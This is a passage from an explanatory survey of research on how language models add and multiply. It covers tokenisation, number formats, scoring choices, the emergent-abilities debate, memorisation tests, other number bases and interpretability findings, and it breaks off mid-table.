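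Singh and Strouse found a slightly different effect, in which GPT-3.5 has difficulty when the answer is longer than the operands. About 60 per cent of random sums of two equally long numbers have an answer one digit longer than the operands. That share is the same for nearly all lengths, so this difficulty would not favour lengths that are multiples of three. Bie and colleagues suspect that the short leftover token is the cause instead.

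In one test, models that split numbers into single-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall, so longer tokens may help a model keep digits aligned, as long as the tokens are all the same length. But all the single-digit models came from Google, and the others came from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies' models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that tokens caused the difference.

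To isolate the effect of tokenization, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, trained small networks to add three-digit numbers, varying the tokens in the question and the answer independently. Networks that wrote the answer digit by digit learned quickly and reliably, while networks that wrote it as a single token did not, however the question was split. They attribute this to networks learning from their errors one token at a time. If a network writes 579 instead of 578 as a single token, the training signal doesn't indicate which digit was wrong.

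The way the question was split into tokens also mattered, though the researchers play this down. The five best networks that used whole-number tokens throughout got 85.3 per cent of sums right, while the five best that split only the question into digits got 98.9 per cent.

On this account, a company's choice of tokeniser changes the task its model learns, so when two models use different tokenisers, their scores partly reflect different tasks. The researchers checked 120 papers on mathematical and numerical reasoning from 2024 and 2025. Only 11 mentioned how the models split numbers, and 83 compared models with different kinds of number token without saying so.

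### Other ways to write a number

In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave models the same 336 calculations in number formats from around the world. A sum written 922,436.38 + 4,359 in the United States becomes 922.436,38 + 4.359 in much of Europe, and in India the first number is written 9,22,436.38. Models did about as well with American commas as with plain digits, and some did better. The other formats were harder, and the European one, which swaps the comma and full stop, was the hardest.

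Many of these errors may have little to do with arithmetic. A model that reads the European 4.359, which means 4359, as a little over four would answer 922440.739 instead of 926795.38 even if it added correctly. The researchers also found that digit groups separated by full stops often come from internet addresses in training text, not from sums. Naming the separators in the prompt barely helped when the models had to answer in the same format, but two solved examples raised accuracy by 20 to 60 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly with every format that used separators. It reads numbers one digit at a time, so commas can't improve its grouping and only interrupt the number.

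Accuracy fell much further, by 66 to 87 per cent on average, when the researchers wrote the digits in other scripts, such as Devanagari or Thai. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 could convert 92 per cent of such numbers into ordinary digits, and GPT-4o 89 per cent. Both models could do the reading and the arithmetic separately, but often failed when they had to combine them and reply in the same script. The most helpful prompt the researchers tried listed the matching digits in the two scripts. Yan and colleagues' test with invented symbols probably measured a similar difficulty.

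#### Spaces and reversed digits

A space between every two digits makes most tokenisers treat each digit as its own token. Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, used this format to train a small network on 300,000 products of numbers with up to five digits, then changed the notation in two other ways. One was to write the answer backwards, so that the network started with the units. The other was to add zeros in front of shorter numbers, so that every problem had the same length. These are the percentages of products that the network got right:

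| Format | 3 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32 | 1 |
| Answer reversed | 97 | 2 |
| Zeros added | 82 | 59 |
| Both | 100 | 100 |

The arithmetic is the same in all four rows. Reversing the answer lets the network produce the digits in the order used by the school method, and the zeros keep every column in a fixed position. The results show how strongly notation affects what a small network can learn. They are weaker evidence about a large model already trained on ordinary text, which may do worse with reversed digits simply because they were rare in that text.

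#### Number words

Changing the notation can also rule it out as the cause of an error. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) had seven models count the items in long lists and give the total in digits, in words or as the last digit alone. The models could count about as far in digits as in words. The ratio between the two ranged from 0.80 to 1.28, with a median of 1.00.

In every notation, Gemini 3.7 Flash often gave a total exactly 100 too low. It wrote "one hundred ninety-seven" for 297, and 0 1 9 9 for 299 when the digits had spaces between them. An error that appears in every notation probably doesn't come from the way a tokeniser groups digits. The same check would work for addition, where tokenisation would be an unlikely cause if a model dropped the same carry in digits, spaced digits and words.

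Such controls can fail too. When asked for only the last digit, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b answered 0 at 53 of 70 list lengths. It had trouble with the format, so its answers are weak evidence about its counting.

### Should the wording matter?

Bie and colleagues argue that testers shouldn't need to look for a better prompt, because an intelligent system "should not depend meaningfully on the form of the prompt" when the intent is clear. This is a reasonable standard for a product, because a wrong answer to a long sum is still a problem for the user even if adding commas would have fixed it.

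The opposing view is that testers must rule out trouble with reading and writing the numbers before they attribute errors to the arithmetic. We do this with people, since someone who gets MMDCCCXLVII + MCMLVI wrong may still be able to add 2847 and 1956. GPT-3.5's results support this view, since anyone who tested it only on plain digits would have concluded that it couldn't add two seven-digit numbers with an eight-digit answer.

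The two sides are asking different questions. Reliable success in one notation is good evidence that a model has a procedure for adding, even if it fails in another. But failure in ordinary notation is strong evidence that the model lacks the general procedure, because school addition works on digits and gives the same result however they are grouped. A model that needs commas has learned something narrower, even if it is a genuine procedure.

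Wording can also change which procedure a model uses. This apparently happened when Raju and Netrapalli told Gemini 2.5 Pro which method of addition to use. A prompt like that tests whether a model can follow instructions, so scores from it aren't comparable with scores from a plain question.

### Finding the answer in the reply

A marking program has to find the answer in a reply before checking it, so it can mark a correct answer wrong because of its format. The program that Bie and colleagues used ignored commas but rejected "1 234" for 1234, although a space between groups of digits is standard in many countries. Reddy and colleagues counted replies with the right value in the wrong format separately from arithmetic errors, which is better for measuring how well a model calculates.

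Reddy and colleagues found that small models often reached their token limit before giving an answer. Limits matter most for models that write long working. GPT-5, for example, averaged more than 8,000 tokens per multiplication at its highest reasoning setting, so a 4,000-token limit would probably have cut off many correct solutions. These would have scored zero and looked like failures to multiply.

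Testers also have to decide how to score unreadable replies. Hou and colleagues left them out. Between 0 and 9 per cent of replies were unreadable, depending on the model, and most of these came from long inputs, where the models were already doing badly. Leaving them out therefore overstates a model's accuracy where it is weakest. The effect was small in this case, since counting unreadable replies as wrong changed the input lengths at which models got half their answers right by at most 5 per cent.

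### What one wrong digit costs

Under exact-match marking, small error rates per digit greatly lower scores on long answers. If a model gets each digit right 99 per cent of the time, and errors in different digits are independent, it gets a 20-digit answer entirely right with probability 0.99²⁰, or 82 per cent. If it gets each digit right 90 per cent of the time, the probability is 0.9²⁰, or 12 per cent.

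| Accuracy per digit | 5-digit answers | 20-digit answers | 100-digit answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

A researcher who gives credit for nearly correct answers must define "nearly". Here are three wrong answers to the sum whose correct answer is 11831536. An edit is one digit inserted, deleted or changed.

| Answer | Mistake | Digits in the right place, from the left | Edits needed | Relative error |
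|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11841536 | One digit too high | 7 of 8 | 1 | 0.08% |
| 1831536 | First digit missing | 1 of 8 | 1 | 85% |
| 11800000 | Rounded | 3 of 8 | 5 | 0.3% |

All three answers score zero on exact match. The one with the missing digit ties for best on edit count but is easily the worst on both other measures. The rounded answer does well on relative error, as any rough estimate would. A low edit count is probably the best of these signs that a model carried out most of a procedure, but it doesn't explain the remaining error.

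A model's score on single digits also does not determine its score on whole answers. A model that gets 90 per cent of digits right might get two digits wrong in every 20-digit answer, for an exact-match score of zero, or it might get nine answers in ten perfect and every digit of the tenth wrong, for a score of 90 per cent. The table's figure of 12 per cent holds only if errors are independent, and for many models they are not, because misaligning the digits ruins a whole answer at once. Reporting both scores would give a much better idea of how a model fails.

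### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Researchers also disagree about what this arithmetic shows about how models improve. Some noticed that small language models got almost no long sums right while much larger ones got many right, with few scores in between. They called this an emergent ability, meaning one that small models lack and that nobody could predict by extrapolating from them. The jump in addition scores may look like the point at which models acquire the algorithm.

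Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), offered a simpler explanation. Suppose the probability $p$ that a model gets a single token right rises smoothly with its number of parameters $N$, for instance as

$$p(N) = \exp\left(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\right), \qquad c > 0,\ \alpha < 0.$$

Because $\alpha$ is negative, $p$ approaches 1 as the model grows. If the answer has $L$ tokens and the errors are independent, then

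$$\text{exact match} \approx p(N)^L.$$

Four models of increasing size might get 50, 70, 90 and 99 per cent of tokens right. On five-token answers, their exact-match scores would be 3, 17, 59 and 95 per cent. Accuracy per token improves steadily, but exact-match scores seem to jump between the second model and the third.

The researchers tested this on four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using products of two-digit numbers and sums of four-digit numbers. Exact-match scores showed the familiar sharp rise with model size, but the improvement was smooth when they scored the same answers by the number of edits needed to correct them. When they tested on many more problems, the small models, which had seemed unable to do the tasks, scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared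 under exact-match or multiple-choice marking. The researchers added that some abilities might still emerge suddenly.

Several replies argue that some do:

- *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared models on multiple-choice exams and still found a tipping point when it measured the probability of the correct answer, a continuous score.
- *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that jumps remain in some tasks, including arithmetic with remainders. It also criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search for jumps in BIG-Bench. Four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent would fall below the threshold, despite the obvious leap.
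- *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures, including word length, jumped together in small models.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) is the most relevant to arithmetic, because it trained addition models that differed only in their random seed. Their results fell into two clusters, and still did when exact match was replaced with a continuous score, the model's loss on the worst token of each answer. Loss measures how little probability the model gave the correct token. The hard cut-off between right and wrong therefore can't be the whole explanation for the clusters. But one bad digit is enough to produce a bad score under either measure, so an average over all the digits would have been a stronger test.

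*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested. For addition, Schaeffer and colleagues' argument shows that a jump in exact match is poor evidence that a model has just acquired an algorithm, but it doesn't show that models improve without ever acquiring one. A smooth average can hide sudden changes if a network masters the digits one position at a time. As *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) suggests, the choice of score also depends partly on what mastering the task means, since an adding machine that gets 90 per cent of digits right hasn't mastered addition by any ordinary standard.

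### Which sums, and how many

A test of "numbers up to 20 digits" may consist mostly of 20-digit numbers. If a program picks evenly from all whole numbers of up to 20 digits, 90 per cent of its picks will have 20 digits, 9 per cent will have 19, and only one in 10 billion will have ten or fewer. To cover every length, the program has to choose the length first, as Bie and colleagues and Shen and colleagues did. Short problems then repeat, so Shen and colleagues' training set had about 8,000 single-digit multiplication problems, though only 100 different ones exist.

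The mix of problems can affect the score more than the choice of model does. GPT-3.5 got about 94 per cent of plain sums right when the answer had no more digits than the operands, and about 8 per cent when it had more. In Singh and Strouse's first test, two thirds of the problems paired numbers of different lengths, so fewer than a quarter should have had a longer answer, and the model scored 75.6 per cent. If all the operands had been equally long, as in the tests by Bie and colleagues, about 60 per cent of the answers would have been longer, and the same model would have scored roughly 42 per cent.

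Researchers sometimes change the mix of problems after seeing the results. Reddy and colleagues started with 500 calculations and removed 109 that had very large numbers and that every model they tried got wrong. This makes sense in a study of number formats, because a problem that every model gets wrong in every format can't show differences between formats. But the resulting scores don't measure how well these models calculate in general.

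Random digits also make some carry patterns much more common than others. About half the columns in a long random sum pass on a carry, and fewer than one in 100,000 random 20-digit sums have no carries. Runs of columns whose digits total 9, which are the hard cases for a model that looks only a few columns ahead, are also rare. Only one or two in 100 random 20-digit sums should have three such columns in a row.

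The number of problems limits what any score can show. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ independent problems right, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If a model answers 90 out of 100 problems correctly, the margin of error is 5.9 percentage points either way, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 84 to 96 per cent. At 50 per cent accuracy on the same number of problems, the margin is almost 10 points. Narrowing it to one point at 90 per cent accuracy takes about 3,500 problems, and few studies have that many for any single length.

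Scores of 0 and 100 per cent are less certain than they look. A model that gets 100 sums out of 100 right could still have an error rate of about 3 per cent. A model that can solve 3 per cent of a set of problems will get none right in a sample of 30 about 40 per cent of the time, which is why Schaeffer and colleagues needed more problems to detect any ability in the small versions of GPT-3.

The margins are wider still if the problems aren't independent. Hou and colleagues put ten problems in each prompt and found that answers in the same reply tended to be right or wrong together. For the reasoning models, 100 problems gave only as much information as about 24 to 48 independent ones. At 90 per cent accuracy, that widens the margin from 6 points to between 9 and 12. Bie and colleagues avoided this by sending each sum in its own prompt, which takes ten times as many requests.

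## Can a model pass by memorising?

A model could do well on a large, fairly marked sample of sums by relying on memory. It might recall a whole sum, such as 25 + 25 = 50, that appeared many times in its training data. It might build the answer to a new sum from memorised parts, such as the totals of pairs of digits. Or it might have been trained on the test itself, because somebody had put the questions and answers on the web. Researchers call this contamination.

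Memorising whole sums helps only with short numbers, since there are far too many long sums to store. Contamination matters only if a test reuses old problems. Building answers from memorised parts is harder to rule out but also harder to object to, since anyone adding on paper recalls that 7 + 6 is 13. It counts against a model only if the method works for some numbers and not for others.

Researchers who train their own network can rule out recall of whole sums by holding some problems back from training. *Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023) reports training a small network on three quarters of the 16,384 possible pairs of seven-digit binary numbers and testing it on the rest. For comparison, the researchers also trained the network on the same questions with random strings as answers. Random answers follow no rule, so the network could only memorise them, and it would have about a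 1 in 256 chance of guessing an answer it had not seen. Outsiders can't hold problems back from a commercial model, so they need other evidence.

### Searching the training data

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, includes a well-known early check for memorisation. With solved examples in its prompt, GPT-3 got 80.2 per cent of three-digit additions and 94.2 per cent of three-digit subtractions right. OpenAI's researchers searched the model's training text for all 2,000 test problems of each kind, written with either a sign or a word such as "plus" between the numbers, and found 17 of the additions and 2 of the subtractions.

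GPT-3 got about 1,600 of the additions right, so the matches found in its training data could explain only about one in a hundred of its correct answers. The search would have missed sums in tables or on receipts, and sums with the numbers in the other order. But even if it missed nine sums out of ten, recall would explain only about a tenth of the correct answers. GPT-3 also did better on subtraction than on addition, although the search found fewer matches for subtraction. We would expect the opposite if it were recalling answers.

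GPT-3's score of 100 per cent on two-digit sums is weaker evidence against memorising. There are only 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers below 100, and training data covering much of the web may well include nearly all of their sums.

The researchers added that GPT-3 often forgot to carry a 1, and took this as a sign that it was trying to compute the answer. That mistake would be odd for a model that looks up whole sums, but natural for one that assembles the answer digit by digit from memorised parts.

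### Frequent numbers

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, argued that a search for whole sums looks for the wrong thing. They used GPT-J-6B, an open model whose training text is public, and counted how often each number appears in that text. Then they asked it to add and multiply a number below 100 and a number up to 50, and to convert units of time. For each task they compared accuracy on the most frequent tenth of the numbers with accuracy on the least frequent tenth. These are the results with 16 solved examples in the prompt:

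| Task | Accuracy | Gap between frequent and rare numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 88.6% | 16.4 points |
| Multiplication | 40.9% | 73.3 points |
| Hours to minutes | 42.8% | 80.1 points |
| Decades to years | 100% | 0 points |

(For the time conversions, they counted how often the number appears near the unit.)

Some of the gap in multiplication probably has nothing to do with memory, because the most frequent numbers are likely to include 1, 2 and 10, which are the easiest to multiply by any method. Razeghi and colleagues say that they are not making a causal claim and may not have eliminated other factors. Their comparison of 24 and 23 is more convincing, since the two are about equally hard to multiply. GPT-J's accuracy was more than 20 points higher for 24, the more frequent number. However, this is only one pair, and they chose it as an illustration.

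The last row of the table suggests that the effect has limits. Converting decades to years means writing a zero after the number, and GPT-J did this perfectly for both frequent and rare numbers. A model can therefore depend heavily on familiar numbers in one task and follow a general rule in another.

In later work, Deng and colleagues suggest that the memorised parts might be small mappings from a few digits of the question to one digit of the answer. Their models first learned the mappings that need the fewest digits, then more complicated ones as training went on. This fits the models' trouble with the middle digits of a product.

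### When the test itself leaks

Contamination is a serious problem for tests with a fixed set of questions. When OpenAI's researchers trained GPT-3, they tried to remove every test they planned to use from the training text, but a bug left some overlaps in. They then flagged every question that shared a run of 13 words with the training text, which was more than half the questions in a quarter of the tests. Scores on the remaining questions were mostly about the same as on the full tests, partly because many matches were false alarms, such as a passage that appeared in the training text without the questions about it.

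Researchers can also check for memorisation by changing the questions. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), which introduced Google's Minerva models, took 100 mathematics problems that a model had answered correctly and with most confidence. The researchers compared them with the training pages, read the 250 closest matches and found none of the questions. They also rewrote 20 problems with new wording or numbers to see whether the model could still solve them.

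Arithmetic testers can draw new numbers for each test, so memorised answers are a risk only when they reuse a list. One of the seven fixed products in sanand0's informal test is 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, a curiosity that probably appears on many web pages, so a model could know the answer without multiplying. Yan and colleagues published their 100,000 sums, which later models may have trained on, but they also published the code for making new ones.

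Testing a model on numbers it hasn't seen doesn't rule out memorisation of the individual steps, because the same digit pairs recur across long sums. Researchers have therefore tried changing how the problem looks while keeping the rule, by using another number base, replacing the digits with new symbols, or swapping the operands.

### Another number base

Base 9 uses only the digits 0 to 8, and addition works as it does in base 10, except that we carry when a column's total reaches 9 instead of 10. In 47 + 36, the units total thirteen, which is one nine and four, so we write 4 and carry 1. The next column is 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 84, compared with 83 in base 10.

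Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, reasoned that a model with a general procedure should do about as well in other bases as in base 10. They gave GPT-4 and three other models 1,000 two-digit sums in each of five bases. To check that a model understood the base, they also asked it which number comes next after a given one. These are GPT-4's scores, in per cent:

| Condition | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
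|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| Told to think step by step | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| Step by step, with 16 solved examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |
| Naming the next number | 98 | 90 | 100 | 91 | 100 |

GPT-4 could usually name the next number in base 9, so misunderstanding the base explains little of the drop from 100 to 23.4 per cent. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but rare. This is good evidence that practice matters. Accuracy also fell more in the rare bases when the numbers had a third and fourth digit. When told to think step by step, GPT-4 got 87.1 per cent of three-digit sums and 83.4 per cent of four-digit sums right in base 10, compared with 32.2 and 14.6 per cent in base 9.

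Sixteen solved examples raised GPT-4's score on two-digit base-9 addition from 38.6 to 88.4 per cent. The examples contain only 32 columns, too few to teach base-9 addition from scratch, so they must mostly have drawn out an ability GPT-4 already had. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

Newer models have done better on some tests of this kind. In *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025), GPT-4o and o1-mini solved all of a set of number puzzles in other bases. A study of repeated attempts shows that longer problems are still hard for some models.

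#### Thirty-two attempts at each problem

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reasoning models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI on adding and multiplying numbers of 1 to 10 digits in base 10 and base 7. Each model had 32 attempts at each of 50 problems for every combination of base, operation and length. A problem counted as solved if at least one attempt was right.

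Every model solved every base-10 addition problem. In base-7 multiplication, 40 per cent of the problems remained unsolved on average after 32 attempts. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, never got a base-7 product right when the operands had seven or more digits.

Solving a problem once in 32 attempts is a low bar. A model that gets each attempt right only 5 per cent of the time will solve a problem 81 per cent of the time, since

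$$1 - 0.95^{32} \approx 0.81.$$

So the perfect result for base-10 addition doesn't mean that these models add reliably. But a model can't get a long sum right by luck, so even one correct answer shows that it can sometimes carry out the calculation. On three-digit sums in base 7, the smallest model got 8 per cent right on the first attempt and 98 per cent within 32 attempts. It evidently had some way of adding in base 7, but used it very unreliably.

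Some of the failures do not look like random slips. On six-digit products in base 7, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model got 14 per cent right at the first attempt and 84 per cent within 32 attempts. With the same 14 per cent chance on every problem, it should have solved about 99 per cent, so some problems must have been much harder for it than others. Liu and colleagues caution that a problem unsolved after 32 attempts may still be solvable with more.

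#### Is base 7 really the same problem?

These comparisons assume that changing the base doesn't change the difficulty. Wu and colleagues point out that this may not hold, since base 11 has an extra digit to learn and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average. Small networks trained from scratch also learn much more easily in some bases than in others, even though they have had no earlier exposure to any base. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) reports that networks learning to divide by 3 need several times fewer examples in bases 6 and 12 than in other bases. When 3 divides the base, the remainder that passes to the next digit depends only on the current digit, so there is less to keep track of.

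A model can also get the right answer without doing any arithmetic in the new base. In an example from *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), a reasoning model had to add 66 and 50 in base 7. It converted them to 48 and 35, added them to get 83, and converted the total back to 146. Another response added the columns directly and got the same result. Both methods are sound, but conversion adds many steps. The product of two ten-digit numbers in base 7 can have 20 digits, so converting it back takes about 20 divisions by 7, in addition to the multiplication in base 10. A model that multiplies well in base 10 could therefore fail in base 7 because the calculation is much longer. Liu and colleagues also stopped each attempt at 10,240 tokens, which may have cut off some of the longest calculations.

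Exact-match scoring can also hide a model's success in using the new base. *Benchmarking Abstract and Reasoning Abilities Through A Theoretical Perspective* (2025) gives the sum 411 + 421200 in base 5 as an example of failure. The correct answer is 422111, and the model wrote 422211. Ignoring the base would have given 421611. The model correctly carried out of the hundreds column, which happens in base 5 but not in base 10, and got only one digit wrong, so the example is weak evidence that the model can't transfer the rule for addition.

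### New symbols for the digits

Yan and colleagues kept base 10 but replaced the digits. They tested 12 leading models on 100,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to about 18 quintillion (2⁶⁴). Every sum appears in both orders, as A + B and B + A. To save money, they ran the proprietary models on only a tenth of the sums.

In one version of the symbol test, the letters u, d, a, i, h, v, e, y, r and c stand for the digits 0 to 9. The sum 1996 + 126 = 2122 becomes dcce + dae = adaa. The prompt explains how to add in columns, gives two worked examples and lists the totals of all 55 pairs of letters. A model therefore doesn't need to remember any addition facts, but it must look them up, usually twice in a column that receives a carry.

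The 12 models did far worse, and the reasoning models among all those tested mostly lost less:

| Model | Ordinary digits | New symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4o | 93.4% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning | 99.2% | 56.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.6% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, reasoning | 74.2% | 27.2% |

The last two rows make the fairest comparison, because DeepSeek made its model by training a Llama model on long written reasoning. That training lowered its score on ordinary digits by a few points and raised its score on symbols by 23. But reasoning barely helped Gemini 2.0 Flash, which got 9.3 per cent of the symbol problems right without it and 10.8 per cent with it.

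Yan and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign of pattern matching, but a pocket calculator, which does carry out an algorithm, would fail this test too. The model also has to find the right entry in the table at every step, which gives it more chances to make a mistake. Letter strings such as "dcce" probably also split into tokens less regularly than numbers do.

In a separate experiment, Yan and colleagues published the symbol scores of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, by length. The last column shows what a model would score if it got each column right 75 per cent of the time, whatever the length, using the middle length of each group:

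| Digits | Qwen2.5-7B | 75% per column |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 55.4% | 56% |
| 4–6 | 24.3% | 24% |
| 7–9 | 9.4% | 10% |
| 10–12 | 3.7% | 4% |
| 13–16 | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| 18–20 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The scores very closely match what we would expect if the model added the new symbols column by column and got one column in four wrong, so noise explains them at least as well as a missing rule does. A shortcut that fails at random columns would also fit, but recalling decimal sums would not. The same model scored only 0.6 per cent in the main symbol test, so that test must have used a different mix of problems or a different prompt. These results are also limited evidence because they come from one small model.

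Accuracy was much lower when familiar digits had new meanings than when letters were used. When each digit stood for a different digit, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 1.3 per cent of sums with one to three digits and none of the longer ones.

People also find unfamiliar number systems difficult. *The cognitive processing of numerical bases* (Göbel, Inglis and Bahnmueller, 2025) reviews evidence that even computer science students struggle with bases other than 10, and that the usual meanings of familiar digits interfere with new ones. In *The Role of Number Notation* (Krajcsi and Szabó, 2012), Hungarian students learned base-4 numbers written in unfamiliar characters and picked the larger of two numbers, none above 63. The researchers excluded 6 of the 30 students, all of whom could presumably add, because their answers suggested that they had misread the system, for example by counting the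 symbols instead of adding their values.

Wu and colleagues suggest that people would do well in an unfamiliar base given enough time, even if they did badly in a hurry. This seems right, but they didn't test people on their sums. The same reasoning is a reason to let models work at length before drawing conclusions about them, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's result on new symbols suggests.

### Swapped operands and uneven scores

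Swapping the operands is a cleaner control, because A + B and B + A use the same digits in the same base. But random errors alone will make a model get one order right and the other wrong in some pairs, so the number of such pairs that Yan and colleagues counted means little until we know how many to expect from random errors.

If a model gets a share $a$ of sums right and its errors are independent, it will get A + B right and B + A wrong with probability $a(1-a)$. For 50,000 pairs, this gives:

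| Model | Accuracy | Expected from random errors | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 33.0% | about 11,000 | 11,918 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.3% | about 12,300 | 13,324 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0% | about 7,100 | 7,442 |

The expected numbers are rough. They would be lower if we allowed for some sums being harder than others, and twice as high if the count includes failures in either order, as one description of the test implies. Still, the observed counts are about what ordinary mistakes would produce, so they show little beyond the fact that these models often add wrongly.

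Yan and colleagues also looked for disagreement that persists. They ran each problem ten times with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counted the pairs in which the model got one order right every time and the other wrong every time. The three small models in the table had only 1, 6 and 151 such pairs out of 50,000, while Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model, had 1,771, or 3.5 per cent. Even if a model had an even chance of getting either order right, random slips would produce this result less than once in 500,000 pairs. The order of the operands therefore affected the model's answers on those sums. It may read one operand less accurately than the other, or it may be using something other than column addition.

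Many models also broke Yan and colleagues' rule that accuracy should never rise with length. They got worse at four to six digits, better at eight to ten and then worse again. However, the way a tokeniser groups digits can also make accuracy go up and down, as it does for GPT-5. Yan and colleagues list scores on ordinary digits at nearly every length for only one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and the pattern is barely visible there. Its accuracy fell steadily from 99 per cent at one digit to 79 per cent at nine, stayed there up to 13 digits, and fell to 52 per cent at 19 before rising to 58 per cent at 20.

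## What do models compute internally when they add and multiply?

Many methods can produce the same correct answers, so researchers have also looked inside the network for the method it uses. They mostly study models that anyone can download, because they need to read and change the network's internal numbers. Nearly all their results concern immediate answers to short sums.

### Reading a network's state and changing it

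A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, the token's state, which changes as it passes through the network's layers. In the open model GPT-J, the list has 4,096 numbers. Attention heads copy information from one token's state to another's, while neurons work on one state at a time. The better a state matches a neuron's particular pattern, the more of its own fixed contribution the neuron adds to that state. In "226 − 68 =", the last token is the equals sign, and the network turns its final state into scores for the next token, which is the answer.

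Researchers read a network's internal states with a probe, a small classifier trained on the states from many sums to predict something such as the units digit of the answer. If the probe does well on new sums, the states contain that information, but the network may not use it.

To find out what the network uses, researchers change its internal activity. In activation patching, they run the network on one sum and store the activity of one part, such as a single neuron. They then run it on a different sum and replace that part's activity with the stored activity. If the answer moves towards that of the first sum, the part helps determine the answer. In ablation, they set a part's activity to zero, or to its average over many sums, and check whether the network still answers correctly.

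### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used these methods on four open models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. All four store short numbers as single tokens, up to about 1,000 in the smaller Llama, so the network has to produce the whole answer in one run.

In the smaller Llama, a few attention heads copy the operands and the operation to the equals sign. A probe could not read the answer at that position before layer 16, halfway through the network, so the later layers must produce it. When the researchers kept only the 200 most influential neurons in each of those layers, about 1.5 per cent, and set the rest to their average activity, the network could still do the arithmetic.

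They then plotted how strongly each of these neurons responded to every pair of operands. One neuron responded to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded when an operand was even, when the result left a certain remainder on division, or when the two operands were equal. No single neuron computes that 226 − 68 is 158, but together they can give 158 the highest score. Suppose one neuron boosts results from 150 to 180, another boosts even numbers, and a third boosts numbers that leave 3 when divided by 5. Only 158, 168 and 178 get all three boosts, and a fourth neuron that boosts results between 100 and 160 would put 158 ahead. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

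They matched 91 per cent of the influential neurons to at least one such rule. When they removed all the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems the rule applied to, and by less on other problems. Removing neurons from all the rules that applied to a particular problem also made the model do much worse than removing the same number from unrelated rules. The neurons that fit a rule therefore seem to carry out the computation the rule describes.

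The claim that the circuit explains 96 per cent of the model's performance needs care, because the figure compares the network's score for the correct answer with its highest score for any answer. A reduced network that ranked the correct answer a close second would still do well on this measure. People also chose the categories by looking at plots, and the researchers acknowledge that this may impose human ideas on the network.

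Surprisingly, more neurons applied, on average, to problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, but their total support for the correct answer was slightly lower in the wrong cases. The model failed because its rules were imprecise, not because it lacked rules for those numbers.

Language models seem to use the same neurons for arithmetic whether a calculation appears in symbols, in a word problem or in Python code. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found a shared set in three Llama models. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, they copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of the failed additions and subtractions. However, the copied activity may simply have contained the answer, since it came from a run that had already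 reached it.

### Numbers on a dial

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a more orderly method. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, of which the models got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent right. They found that a network represents a number $a$ approximately as a combination of nine quantities: $a$ itself, and a cosine and a sine for each of four periods $T$:

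$$a,\quad \cos\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right),\quad \sin\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right), \qquad T = 2,\ 5,\ 10,\ 100.$$

Each cosine and sine give the position of a hand on a dial that goes round once every $T$ numbers. On the dial with period 10, 36 and 46 share a position because both end in 6. Since $a$ itself keeps growing while the hands go round, the shape is a helix, like a spring. To add two numbers, the network would turn each hand by the sum of the two angles. For 36 + 59:

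| Period of dial | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Sum of angles | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
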